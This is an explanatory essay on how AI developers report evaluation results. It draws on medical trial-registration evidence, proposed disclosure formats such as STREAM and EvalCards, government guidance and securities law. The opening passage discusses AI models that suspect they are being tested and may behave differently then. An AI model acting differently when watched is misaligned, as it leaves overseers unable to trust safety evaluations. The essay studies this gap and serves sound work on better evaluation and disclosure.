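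A model can suspect a test without writing it down, so counting the runs in which it voices suspicion may miss some cases. In its August report, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its safety argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Comparing the runs with voiced suspicion to the rest also doesn't prove that suspicion changed the behaviour, because the model may be most suspicious in the least realistic scenarios, and these may also differ in how tempting they make misbehaviour. Researchers get better evidence by changing whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the scenario otherwise the same, for example by making the set-up more realistic or suppressing the internal signals that go with suspicion.

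Even an imperfect count of the runs in which the model suspected a test would help readers judge how much evidence they have. Zero failures in 1,000 independent runs would normally put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate. If the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, only the other 40 show directly how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and the upper limit from those 40 is about 7%.

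## Evidence from medicine on whether reporting rules work

A requirement to publish how often a model suspected it was being tested would be a reporting rule. AI developers have little experience with such rules, but medical researchers have worked under them for decades and measured their effects. Registering trials in advance probably reduced selective reporting, but checklists alone have done little, at least when nobody was assigned to check reports against them.

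### The same trials in two sets of records

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application, specify its methods beforehand, and later submit the results, including the raw data. Medical journals receive only what companies and researchers send them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA records with journal publications for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients.

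The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive on their primary outcome, the measure the researchers had named in advance as the main test of the drug. Journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 negative or questionable trials, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published as if they were positive, and three were published as not positive. A doctor who read every published article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful. Nine of the 11 misleading articles left out the primary outcome, and the other two reported it less prominently than a better result.

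In the journals, patients on the drugs did better than patients on a placebo by an average of 0.41 standard deviations. In the FDA's files the average was 0.31, so the drugs did work, but the journals overstated the benefit by about a third. The published trials alone averaged 0.37 in the FDA's files. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.10 gap, and misleading articles account for the other 0.04. An audit of the published articles, like the audits of system cards, could not have found the 0.06 that came from leaving out trials.

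The study could not determine who was responsible. Companies and researchers may not have submitted the negative results, or editors may have rejected them.

### Slanted abstracts and expert readers

The experiments on negotiation and vaccine headlines tested students and members of the public. Medicine has similar evidence on experts. Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, collected abstracts of cancer trials whose primary outcome was not statistically significant but whose conclusions made the treatment sound better than the results did. They randomly gave 300 clinicians, all of whom ran trials, wrote about them or reviewed grants, either a published abstract or a version rewritten without the slant. (The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* has this the wrong way round and describes the slanted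 versions as the rewritten ones.)

Clinicians who read the slanted abstract rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval was 0.07 to 1.35, so the effect could be trivial or more than a full point. They also rated the trial as slightly less rigorous, so being somewhat suspicious did not fully protect them. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found such slant in 57% of the abstracts of 93 heart trials with non-significant primary outcomes.

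A later trial with a similar design, described in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, had a more encouraging result. The readers were 567 Japanese primary care doctors. An overstated conclusion did not significantly change how beneficial they thought the treatment was, and they considered that conclusion less valid. These abstracts clearly reported the primary outcomes, which may be why the doctors were harder to mislead.

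General warnings seem less useful. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, readers' confidence in the results averaged 4.4 out of 10 with a limitations section and 4.6 without one, a difference that chance could easily explain. For a benchmark chart, this suggests printing the one-attempt score next to the best-of-five score instead of adding a sentence about the limits of benchmarks.

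### Heart trials before and after registration

ClinicalTrials.gov, a public American registry, opened in 2000. Researchers enter a trial's design and its primary and secondary outcomes, so that anyone can compare the plan with the published article. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which were registered before publication, two (8%) did.

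The best evidence that registration contributed comes from the later trials' other outcomes. Twelve of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure that was not the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in about half of the trials, which is close to the earlier rate. Some of these successes would be due to chance. A useless drug tested on 20 independent outcomes has a 40% chance of showing a significant benefit on at least one.

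Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the fall. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused it. Two possible causes are better routine heart care, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute's closer involvement in running the trials. They ruled out a switch from placebos to tougher comparisons, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods.

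Another possible cause is a change in what the trials measured. In the paper's list of trials, 16 of the 30 primary outcomes before 2000 were measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which are often easier to improve than survival. Afterwards, only four of 25 were. But this doesn't explain the whole fall. Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and other medical events, the share showing a benefit also fell, from seven of 14 to one of 21.

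A more serious problem is that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the registry opened, so their researchers had planned them, and probably started many of them, before they could register. Registration may still have fixed the choice of outcomes before anyone knew the results, but it was not fully the advance commitment that the word suggests.

### Newer antidepressants

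Erick Turner, who led the antidepressant study, later repeated it for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. By then, leading journals had made registration a condition of publication, and a 2007 law required companies to register many trials and report the results. The follow-up, by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), found less selective reporting:

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
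| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Non-positive trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Average effect in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The 11% is four of 37 trials; the original study counted three of 36. The overstatement in journals halved from 0.10 to 0.05, but as a share of the true effect it fell only from 32% to 21%. It disappeared when the analysis included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

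The follow-up also lists registry numbers for the trials that have them. Of the 15 newer trials that were not positive, eight have a number, and journals accurately reported six of them. Of the seven without a number, journals accurately reported one, and the other six were never published. This fits the idea that a public record makes a trial harder to hide, but five of those six unpublished trials tested a single drug, vilazodone. Companies that intend to publish may also be more willing to register.

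Registration did not stop every misleading report. Two registered trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, each failed on its primary outcome. One article pooled their results, used a different method from the FDA's to account for patients who had dropped out, and highlighted a significant benefit. Enforcement of the 2007 law was also weak. According to Turner and colleagues, the government had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

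### Registered outcomes that editors did not check

Registration lets readers compare a report with its plan, but someone has to make the comparison. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of 2015. They looked for outcomes that had been dropped, added or changed in status, and counted a change as correct reporting if the trial's authors declared it.

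Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each. The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters they received.

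Editors gave several reasons. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* said that they lacked space for every planned outcome, although both had found room for outcomes that were not planned. The *New England Journal of Medicine* also said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took the researchers between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that specifying outcomes in advance was important but "not an altar at which to worship", because the original plan can turn out to be wrong.

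The last argument justifies allowing changes, but not hiding them. *Annals* also said that the discrepancies it examined did not alter how readers should interpret the trials. That may be true of many of the 58, because COMPare counted discrepancies and did not test whether they changed a trial's conclusion. But an earlier review cited by Goldacre and colleagues included eight studies of how switching affected the published results, and these found that switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in half the trials.

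### Checklists and people who check

All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, a checklist first published in 1996, though the *New England Journal of Medicine* told the COMPare team that it had never required authors to comply. A review by Lucy Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, and five of those differences were statistically significant. But none of the evaluations was randomised, and well-run journals may be more likely both to endorse a checklist and to publish good reports.

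Three later studies randomly assigned manuscripts, so they give better evidence about particular ways of using the checklist. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) gave authors a checklist customised to their type of trial. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) emailed reviewers the ten most important items that authors often reported badly, in one experiment on trial results and another on trial plans. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) had a CONSORT expert check each manuscript and tell the authors exactly what to add.

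| Method | Manuscripts analysed | Gain in items adequately reported, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Customised checklist for authors | 197 | 4 (−2 to 10) |
| Reminder to reviewers of trial results | 243 | 3 (−3 to 8) |
| Reminder to reviewers of trial plans | 178 | 0.5 (−5 to 6) |
| Expert check with specific requests | 24 | 18 (4 to 32) |

The expert took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. The expert check is the only method in the table with a clear benefit, but the evidence comes from 24 manuscripts at one journal. The journal rejected six of them, and the researchers filled in the missing final scores with a formula that gave the highest scores to the manuscripts that had started out worst. The intervals in the table also overlap, so the gap between an expert check and a reminder may be smaller than it looks.

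The latest version of the checklist, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), makes trial reports easier to check. It adds seven items, revises three and deletes one, for a total of 30. A new section on open science covers where readers can find the trial's registration, protocol, statistical analysis plan and data. Authors must also explain important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes they had not planned, and state how many participants they analysed for each outcome. However, a journal can endorse the checklist without comparing any of its articles with their protocols.

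### Registering AI tests in advance

For AI, the equivalent of a primary outcome would be one score that the developer names in advance, along with the number of attempts, the harness and the baseline. The developer could still report other scores, but readers would know which one it had chosen before it saw the results. A public list of planned tests would also let readers notice missing scores.

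Registration is easier to evade in AI testing than in drug trials. A drug trial can take years and involve hundreds of patients, so a company can hardly run it in secret and then register it as new. A developer can run many benchmarks in hours, look at the scores and register only the tests that went well. Models may also change from week to week, so a plan written for one version can soon become outdated. No regulator holds all of the developers' results, so nobody can compare them with the published ones as Turner and colleagues did for antidepressants. However, outside checkers can rerun a public benchmark far more easily than a drug trial.

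*Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, proposes requiring advance registration for AI research. It notes that AI conferences and journals do not currently require it, and that researchers in other fields recommend it even though it can cause stress and lengthen projects. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the checklist for chemical and biological tests, gives full credit on one item only if the developer reports whether it had registered in advance how it would interpret the results. The developer can register this publicly or with a credible third party, which would suit tests too sensitive to describe in public. Reuel and colleagues ask whether the makers of a test published their plan before building it, including their rules for selecting and excluding tasks.

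A few researchers have tried registration. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses the problem of researchers seeing results before they register by committing to test unreleased models. (P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.) The researchers first ran 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026, they registered their protocol and the rules for which future models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would qualify. They used the first model to qualify, Grok 4.20, for the confirmatory test and five later models to see whether the result persisted.

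Registering a test method before a model's release works well for outsiders, who can't adjust their method to a model they don't have. A developer's staff can test a model long before its release, so they would have to register before training produced a version worth testing, or let an outsider keep the test questions until the model was final.

*Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system for generating personalised content, shows how registration can work while a system is still changing. The researchers fixed the final dataset, the scoring rules and when they would stop. They limited how many times they could modify the system and kept every failed attempt. After seeing the final dataset, they could not tune a new version on it and present the result as fresh confirmation. A developer could adopt the same rules without freezing its model for months.

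Someone would still have to compare the plans with the reports. At COMPare's rate of one to seven hours per trial, checking a system card with 60 registered tests would take one person 1.5 to 10.5 working weeks. Software could do much of this comparison if developers registered the settings and reported the scores in a standard format.

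## What an evaluation report should disclose

Researchers proposed four reporting formats between April 2025 and June 2026, and government institutes that test AI have added guidance. All of these are voluntary. The proposals overlap on basics such as how a test was scored, but they differ on who should supply the information. They mostly don't cover the tests and attempts that a developer leaves out of its report.

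### STREAM

Researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, METR, SecureBio, Stanford and other organisations published STREAM, the checklist for chemical and biological tests, in August 2025. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. On each of the 28 criteria, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point if it also gives the further details required.

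| Group (number of criteria) | What the report must state | An example of what the full point adds |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | The ability and threat that the test concerns; whether a score could show that the ability is present or absent; a sample question and answer | Whether testers set the score thresholds before or after the test |
| Construction and grading (9) | Number of questions; answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key. For human graders: who they were, how they graded, how far they agreed. For an AI grader: which model, its instructions, whether anyone checked it | If testers used only part of a test, how they chose that part |
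| Elicitation (3) | Model version; active safeguards; methods used to get the best performance | How the tested version's abilities differ from the released one's |
| Performance (3) | Summary scores; uncertainty; results under other conditions, or a statement that there are none | Number of runs |
| Baseline (5) | With a human baseline: who took part, their scores, their time and resources. Without one: the reason, and another comparison | How testers motivated the participants |
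| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion about risk; what evidence would have changed it; expected improvement in the near future; time available to consider the results; disagreements | Whether testers registered the conditions in advance |

The report itself has to contain this information. A developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The researchers consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion, and none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues checked came close.

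STREAM lets testers choose the uncertainty measure, which can produce an interval that is too narrow. One of its model answers gives an average score of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Variation between runs alone would produce an interval about that wide, so the interval shows how the score might change if testers repeated the same questions, but not if they used other questions on the same subject. On a test with 48 questions, the size used in another model answer, the uncertainty from the choice of questions could be as large as 14 points either way.

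Thresholds need the same care, because a developer can state one, register it in advance and still draw a conclusion that the test was too small to support. In another model answer, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. But on a single run of 48 independent questions, a model with a true level of 65% would score below 60% about one time in five.

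STREAM would also need changes before anyone applied it to launch charts, because it is meant for evaluations of dangerous abilities, where the main worry is a score that is too low. In its sample answer on elicitation, testers generate five responses per question, keep the best, and try again on questions with low scores. This makes sense when testers want to know the most harm a model could do, but it would inflate the result in a launch chart, because nobody retries the questions the model has already answered correctly.

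The criterion on testing under other conditions would be useful in both settings. Its sample answer describes a hypothetical AI model whose score rises from 47.3% to 52.6% with better supporting software, then to 63.7% with a larger computing budget and the best of five attempts. A reader can attribute the first 5.3 points to the software, but can't divide the other 11.1 between the budget and the extra attempts because both changed at once. Testers who want to explain a score should change one condition at a time.

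### Audit Cards, EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

The other three formats have confusingly similar names. Audit Cards describe the people who carried out a test, EvalCards briefly summarize a model's results, and Evaluation Cards are pages that software assembles from already published results.

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, published in April of that year, start from the observation that readers cannot judge a test without knowing about the tester. They drew on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. An audit card covers six subjects:

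- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and what later changes would make the result out of date
- how they evaluated it
- what access to the model, computing power and time they had
- how they were chosen and who paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

For all six, auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The card can be a section of a system card instead of a separate document.

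Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports by developers and outside testers. Only seven gave any information about access, only three gave any about how the auditors were chosen and paid, and none got full marks on either subject. An outside tester who has two days, a model with its safeguards on and a contract from the developer may find nothing for reasons that have little to do with the model's safety.

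*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., November 2025) proposes a much shorter document that a developer would publish with each model. It lists the languages and kinds of input tested. For each benchmark, it gives the ability measured, the scoring rule, the score without worked examples in the prompt (the "zero-shot" score), and any score obtained with other prompts. A separate section reports safety tests in the same way. The format does not require confidence intervals, the number of runs or the number of questions.

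The card's strength is that it uses a shared prompting condition. When Dhar and colleagues filled one in for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, they found zero-shot scores for only three of nine capability benchmarks, which left six visible blanks. The safety section was less informative because OLMo's developers had published one average, 80.6, for six sets of safety questions. A model that scored about 97 on five sets and zero on the sixth would have the same average.

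The Evaluation Cards format, which Reuel and colleagues released in June 2026 with the audit of 100,000 results, uses software to collect public results instead of relying on developers to fill in a form. The software notes whether a test's settings are missing, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores differ between test setups or between organisations. It also traces each score to a particular part of a benchmark. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH to the advanced part of a version called MATH-500.

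Reuel and colleagues give no grades and set no pass mark. They also left out most decisions that testers make before or during a run, such as pilot tests, because published documents rarely record them. That keeps the format practical, but a reader who suspects that testers selected their results needs this information. The format has a field for a link to an advance registration, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

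### Guidance from government institutes

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026 guidance for outside testers, goes further than the four formats on unreported attempts. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan.

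Testers should record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. They should also divide the questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploration, 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Keeping the last set untouched prevents testers from choosing a prompt that happens to suit the questions used for the final score. However, scoring fewer questions makes the result less precise. With 400 questions, the final set has only 80 to 120, so the 95% margin of error around a score near 50% grows from 5 points to between 9 and 11. The International Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester with a small benchmark would do better to adjust prompts on questions from another source.

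Under the guidance, a fair comparison between models always requires grading the answers in the same way, but the prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. The report should then show that the testers made a similar effort for each model, which is harder to document than identical settings.

Testers should report confidence intervals, document the number of trials, and disclose when a model voices suspicion that it is being tested. The International Network calls advance registration best practice. Its guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes tests of how they tend to behave, attempts to break their safeguards, and most questions specific to agents, so it does not formally apply to the blackmail study or the sandbox tests.

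*What information should AI evaluators share?*, an article from Canada's innovation department (ISED), lists the minimum that any evaluator should disclose: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations, including statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. It also defines a 95% interval as the range of scores to expect on a different set of similar questions. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, that range is 74% to 89%. This definition would rule out an interval based only on repeated runs on the same questions.

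Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, also recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against general claims based on narrow tests, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. A second publication, announced in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks may confuse different notions of performance. This happens when readers assume that an interval for repeated runs also covers new questions.

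### Adoption

None of the papers introducing the four formats names a developer that has committed to using one. Evaluation Cards depend least on developers' commitment, because outsiders can make them from public results. Reuel and colleagues are working to integrate them into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether people would use EvalCards or find them helpful.

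Developers meet some of the requirements without adopting a whole format. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it ran safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, to reflect most use, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. This clearly discloses the elicitation and lets readers see that the two groups of scores describe the models under different conditions, so the safety scores may not apply to someone who selects the highest setting.

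### Matching the repair to the omission

The table lists what a developer could publish to supply each kind of missing context. "None" means none of the formats or guidance described above requires the item. STREAM formally applies only to chemical and biological tests, so most launch charts have no equivalent requirement even for the items it covers.

| Missing fact | What to publish | Who requires or recommends it | What a reader could then work out |
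|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts and runs | Attempts per task, how testers combined them, and number of full runs | STREAM, International Network | Whether two scores are comparable |
| Variants and settings tried | The number tried before the reported one | None; the International Network asks testers to keep records | How much of the best score to put down to luck |
| Tests not shown | A dated list of all tests run, or at least their number | None | The lowest plausible average over all the tests |
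| Uncertainty | An interval, with the kind of variation it covers | STREAM, ISED and NIST, for the interval | Whether chance could explain a gap |
| Results for each task | A file of results, showing which tasks belong together | None | A paired comparison and a clustered error |
| Like-for-like baseline | The other model's score with the same attempts and equal effort | None in full; EvalCards have one shared prompting condition | How much of a gain comes from the model |
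| Elicitation limits | Prompts, tools, computing budget and time spent | STREAM | Whether more effort might raise a low score |
| Exclusions | Number, reasons, and whether testers had seen the results | STREAM, except for the timing | The range of scores with the excluded tasks put back |
| Tested and released versions | Whether they are identical, and any known differences | STREAM | Whether the score applies to the product |
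| Suspicion of a test | The share of runs in which the model voices it | International Network, for capability tests only | The worst-case failure rate in the other runs |
| What would have changed the conclusion | The threshold and when testers set it | STREAM | How far the result was from the threshold, in standard errors |
| Overlap with training data | Separate scores on public and unpublished questions | None; ISED recommends keeping some questions back | A rough estimate of how much familiarity raised the score |
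| Testers' independence | Who they are, who paid them and what access they had | Audit Cards; ISED, for conflicts of interest | How much weight to give the result |

Some of these calculations need only one extra fact. Suppose the developer in the forty-task example excludes six tasks and reports 18 out of 34, or 53%. A reader who knows about the six can calculate that the full score would be between 45%, if the model failed them all, and 60%, if it solved them all. If the developer also discloses that the model had failed all six before they were excluded, the reader can calculate that the full score is 45%.

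The number of tests run would be just as useful. If a developer disclosed that it ran 31 tests and reported 12, readers still wouldn't see the missing results, but they would know that most of the results were missing. None of the standards requires developers to disclose even this number. The standards cover how developers describe the tests they report, and the antidepressant trials show how many results can go unreported.

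### Rewriting the forty-task announcement

The invented announcement read, "Scores 65%, up from 40%." An honest version can still fit on a slide:

"Solves 18 of 40 tasks on the first try, against 16 for the old model, a gap that chance could explain."

The raw counts show how small the test was and that the models were two tasks apart. "On the first try" gives the number of attempts and makes the comparison fair. If the developer thinks the result with five attempts is useful to customers, it can add a second sentence: "With five tries per task it solves 26; we have not tested the old model this way." The 65% no longer appears next to the old model's 40%, so readers aren't led to subtract one from the other.

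For a benchmark with thousands of tasks, percentages would be easier to read than counts. The developer could then print the number of tasks under the chart and put an error bar on each score.

These facts belong beside the number because people copy the number without the rest of the document. A journalist quotes the announcement, an investor sees a screenshot, and a rival puts the score in its own table. None of these includes the appendix. Even a qualification in the same sentence can be too vague to help, as "experimental chat version" was in Meta's announcement of Llama 4.

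STREAM's single-document rule solves only part of this problem, because a developer can comply by putting the number of attempts on page 140. Dhar and colleagues go further and argue that a summary of the results should appear wherever people download or use the model, so that it is "hard to miss". Evaluation Cards open in a plain-language view, which shows a missing prompt setting as the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

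A report should state a fact beside the headline number if omitting it would change which model seems better or whether a model seems safe. For the forty-task result, those facts are the number of attempts, the sample size and the matching baseline. For a reassuring safety result, they are more likely to be the number of runs, the elicitation effort and how often the model suspected it was being tested. The temperature setting can go in an appendix if changing it would barely affect the score.

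### Dangerous details and trade secrets

Some disclosures could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, addresses this in Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which sorts information about biological tests into three tiers:

| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, biological field, general method, participants' backgrounds, models tested, harmless sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings, results on public benchmarks, limitations |
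| 2 | Trusted governments, researchers, developers and others | Full threat scenarios, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, ways of enhancing the model's performance |
| 3 | Those responsible for preventing harm | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test questions |

Most of the repairs in the earlier table belong in the first tier, because publishing the number of attempts, an interval or the number of excluded questions would not help anyone make a weapon. The conflict is over elicitation. Under STREAM, developers would describe their methods publicly and in detail, except for sensitive parts, while the Frontier Model Forum would share most of the details only with trusted experts. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted the details to be public, but the group did not reach a consensus. One compromise is to publish the general approach and the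 hours spent on elicitation, which would at least let readers distinguish a serious attempt from a brief one.

The case for publishing evaluation details is strongest when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Some of the experts argued for more openness then, because the claim needs outside scrutiny and the details are less likely to help an attacker if the ability really is absent. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk. How much the developer discloses then depends on the result, which normally invites cherry-picking. This does less harm if the developer always publishes the risk level, because readers still learn that the model is dangerous without getting details that could help an attacker.

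STREAM accepts confirmation from a third party in place of sensitive details, and this can address the remaining doubt. Readers then have to trust the third party, so they need to know who it is, what it saw and who paid for the work, all of which an audit card would include.

ISED suggests that independent bodies keep a large share of each benchmark private so that test questions stay out of later models' training data. The developer can still publish the number of questions, describe how experts wrote and checked them, and give an example.

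Developers may want to withhold more than trade secrecy justifies. A competitor could copy a harness or training method but would learn very little from a sample size. A full list of internal tests is a harder case because it could reveal what products a company is planning. The company could give a dated list to an outside body and publish only the number of tests in each subject.

Developers may also fear that publishing weak results will make them look worse than less candid competitors. Dhar and colleagues reply that regulators increasingly expect disclosure, but this does not help a company that publishes first. A disclosure rule for every developer would address the fear better, because customers could no longer mistake a competitor's unpublished results for good ones.

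### Cost and speed

Developers often write system cards just before a launch, when their staff have little time. To limit the extra work, STREAM asks mainly for information that testers already have. In STREAM's own sample answers, a few sentences were enough for many criteria. The paper also provides a template and expresses the hope that it might save time, but does not measure this.

Developers can add some of the missing context with almost no work. They can calculate a confidence interval in seconds from results they already have, and the number of attempts is in the test settings. A fair baseline can be expensive if it means running an old model five times on long agent tasks. But the developer in the forty-task example already had one-attempt scores for both models, so it could have published a fair comparison without running more tests.

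Human baselines can cost much more, particularly if experts have to spend hours in a laboratory. STREAM allows a developer to explain why it has no human baseline and offer another comparison. ISED recommends that the amount of disclosure depend on a system's risks, so a small company with a translation tool would not have to write a report designed for a model that might help to make weapons.

Duplicate reporting is a more reasonable complaint. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes a single format, designed to satisfy three sets of rules, for reporting the risks of models that companies use internally. Reuel and colleagues go further and use software to copy the information, because forms that people must fill in by hand have rarely been widely adopted. But software can only copy what a developer has published, so it can't supply missing numbers.

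One of the STREAM criteria is how much time the safety team had to consider the results before release. If the team had only two days, the lack of time explains a thin report but also gives readers a reason to doubt its conclusion.

### Forms without substance

A developer can complete every field in a disclosure form and still tell readers very little. Dhar and colleagues use the term "compliance washing" for meeting a disclosure rule with information that is incomplete, selectively positive or based on weak methods. Their own format is vulnerable to it because developers choose the benchmarks and don't have to report every one they run.

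Specific questions make empty answers harder to write. STREAM avoids vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, and instead asks what experience the question-writers had and whether someone independent reviewed the answers. Five people scored two reports with a late draft of STREAM to test whether different people would reach the same verdicts, and the wording was then clarified.

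Some criteria deliberately give full credit for admitting that something was not done. For example, Staufer and colleagues would give full marks to a report that states and justifies the lack of any outside review. The admission is useful information, and penalizing it would encourage silence or a token review.

The greater danger is that readers mistake good documentation for safety. STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test could get full marks. STREAM warns against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. A developer that advertised a full score on a launch page would mislead readers about the model's safety, even if the score was accurate. A score of "28 out of 28" would be impossible, since no more than 23 criteria can apply to one test.

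Even specific questions need someone to check the answers, as the medical experiments with checklists suggest.

### Too much for readers

Full disclosure could make the important facts hard to find, as Grossman feared it would for buyers. Up to 18 STREAM criteria can apply to each test, and another five apply to the report as a whole, so a report on 12 tests could need as many as 221 answers. The template reduces that number by letting developers describe shared settings once, but the result would still be far too long for most customers and journalists.

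Readers differ more in how much detail they need than in which facts they need. Evaluation Cards provide two views of the same record. The summary view has a short note on what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use, while the research view lists individual settings. Because both views use the same data, a journalist can start with the summary and a specialist can check it against the research view.

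A summary still leaves things out, and whoever chooses the "main caveat" can choose a harmless one. Developers could reduce this risk by deciding what the summary will contain before they see the results. For instance, a company could show the benchmarks from its previous launch, mark any it has dropped and explain why, and list new ones separately. The chart would stay short, and the company could not leave out a disappointing score without showing that it had dropped the benchmark.

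## Laws and outside review that reach misleading omissions

A developer that follows no voluntary reporting format can still break the law by making a true but misleading statement. Several laws cover such statements, but they differ in how they treat silence and in whom they protect. Securities law protects investors, consumer law protects customers, and the newest AI laws mainly concern catastrophic risks.

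### What investors can sue over

Rule 10b-5(b), a central American rule against securities fraud, forbids false statements of material fact and also forbids leaving out a material fact if doing so makes the company's other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the overall picture.

In *Macquarie*, the 2024 case on half-truths and pure omissions, investors argued that the company had broken a separate rule requiring it to report known trends. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that such an omission supports a claim under Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes something the company did say misleading. The Court contrasted a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert.

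Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Rule 10b-5 already applied to its private share sales, but a public market makes lawsuits easier. If a misleading statement affects the price of an actively traded share, investors can usually sue even if they never read it. They still have to prove that the company meant to mislead or was reckless.

System cards could count as statements to investors, although developers write them for a technical audience. In the *Carter-Wallace* case (1998), a federal appeals court held that detailed drug advertisements in medical journals could fall under the securities fraud rule, because financial analysts might use them to value the company. Developers also can't assume that a few bad results are immaterial. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy argued that it did not have to disclose reports of users losing their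 sense of smell, because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that such reports can be material even without statistical significance.

The law is stricter about the registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue if the company left out a material fact that the disclosure rules required, even if the omission made no other statement misleading. They don't have to prove intent. A company that says nothing about a known trend in its registration statement may therefore be liable to buyers, but not under Rule 10b-5(b) if it says nothing about the trend in a later quarterly report. The Securities and Exchange Commission can act in either case.

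In an amended registration statement filed on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for faster AI progress. It wrote that it based this on its expectations and overall pace, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". That phrase would be a half-truth if Anthropic's own measurements showed that its current models had already met the threshold. METR's public estimate of about twice the old rate doesn't establish this, because METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

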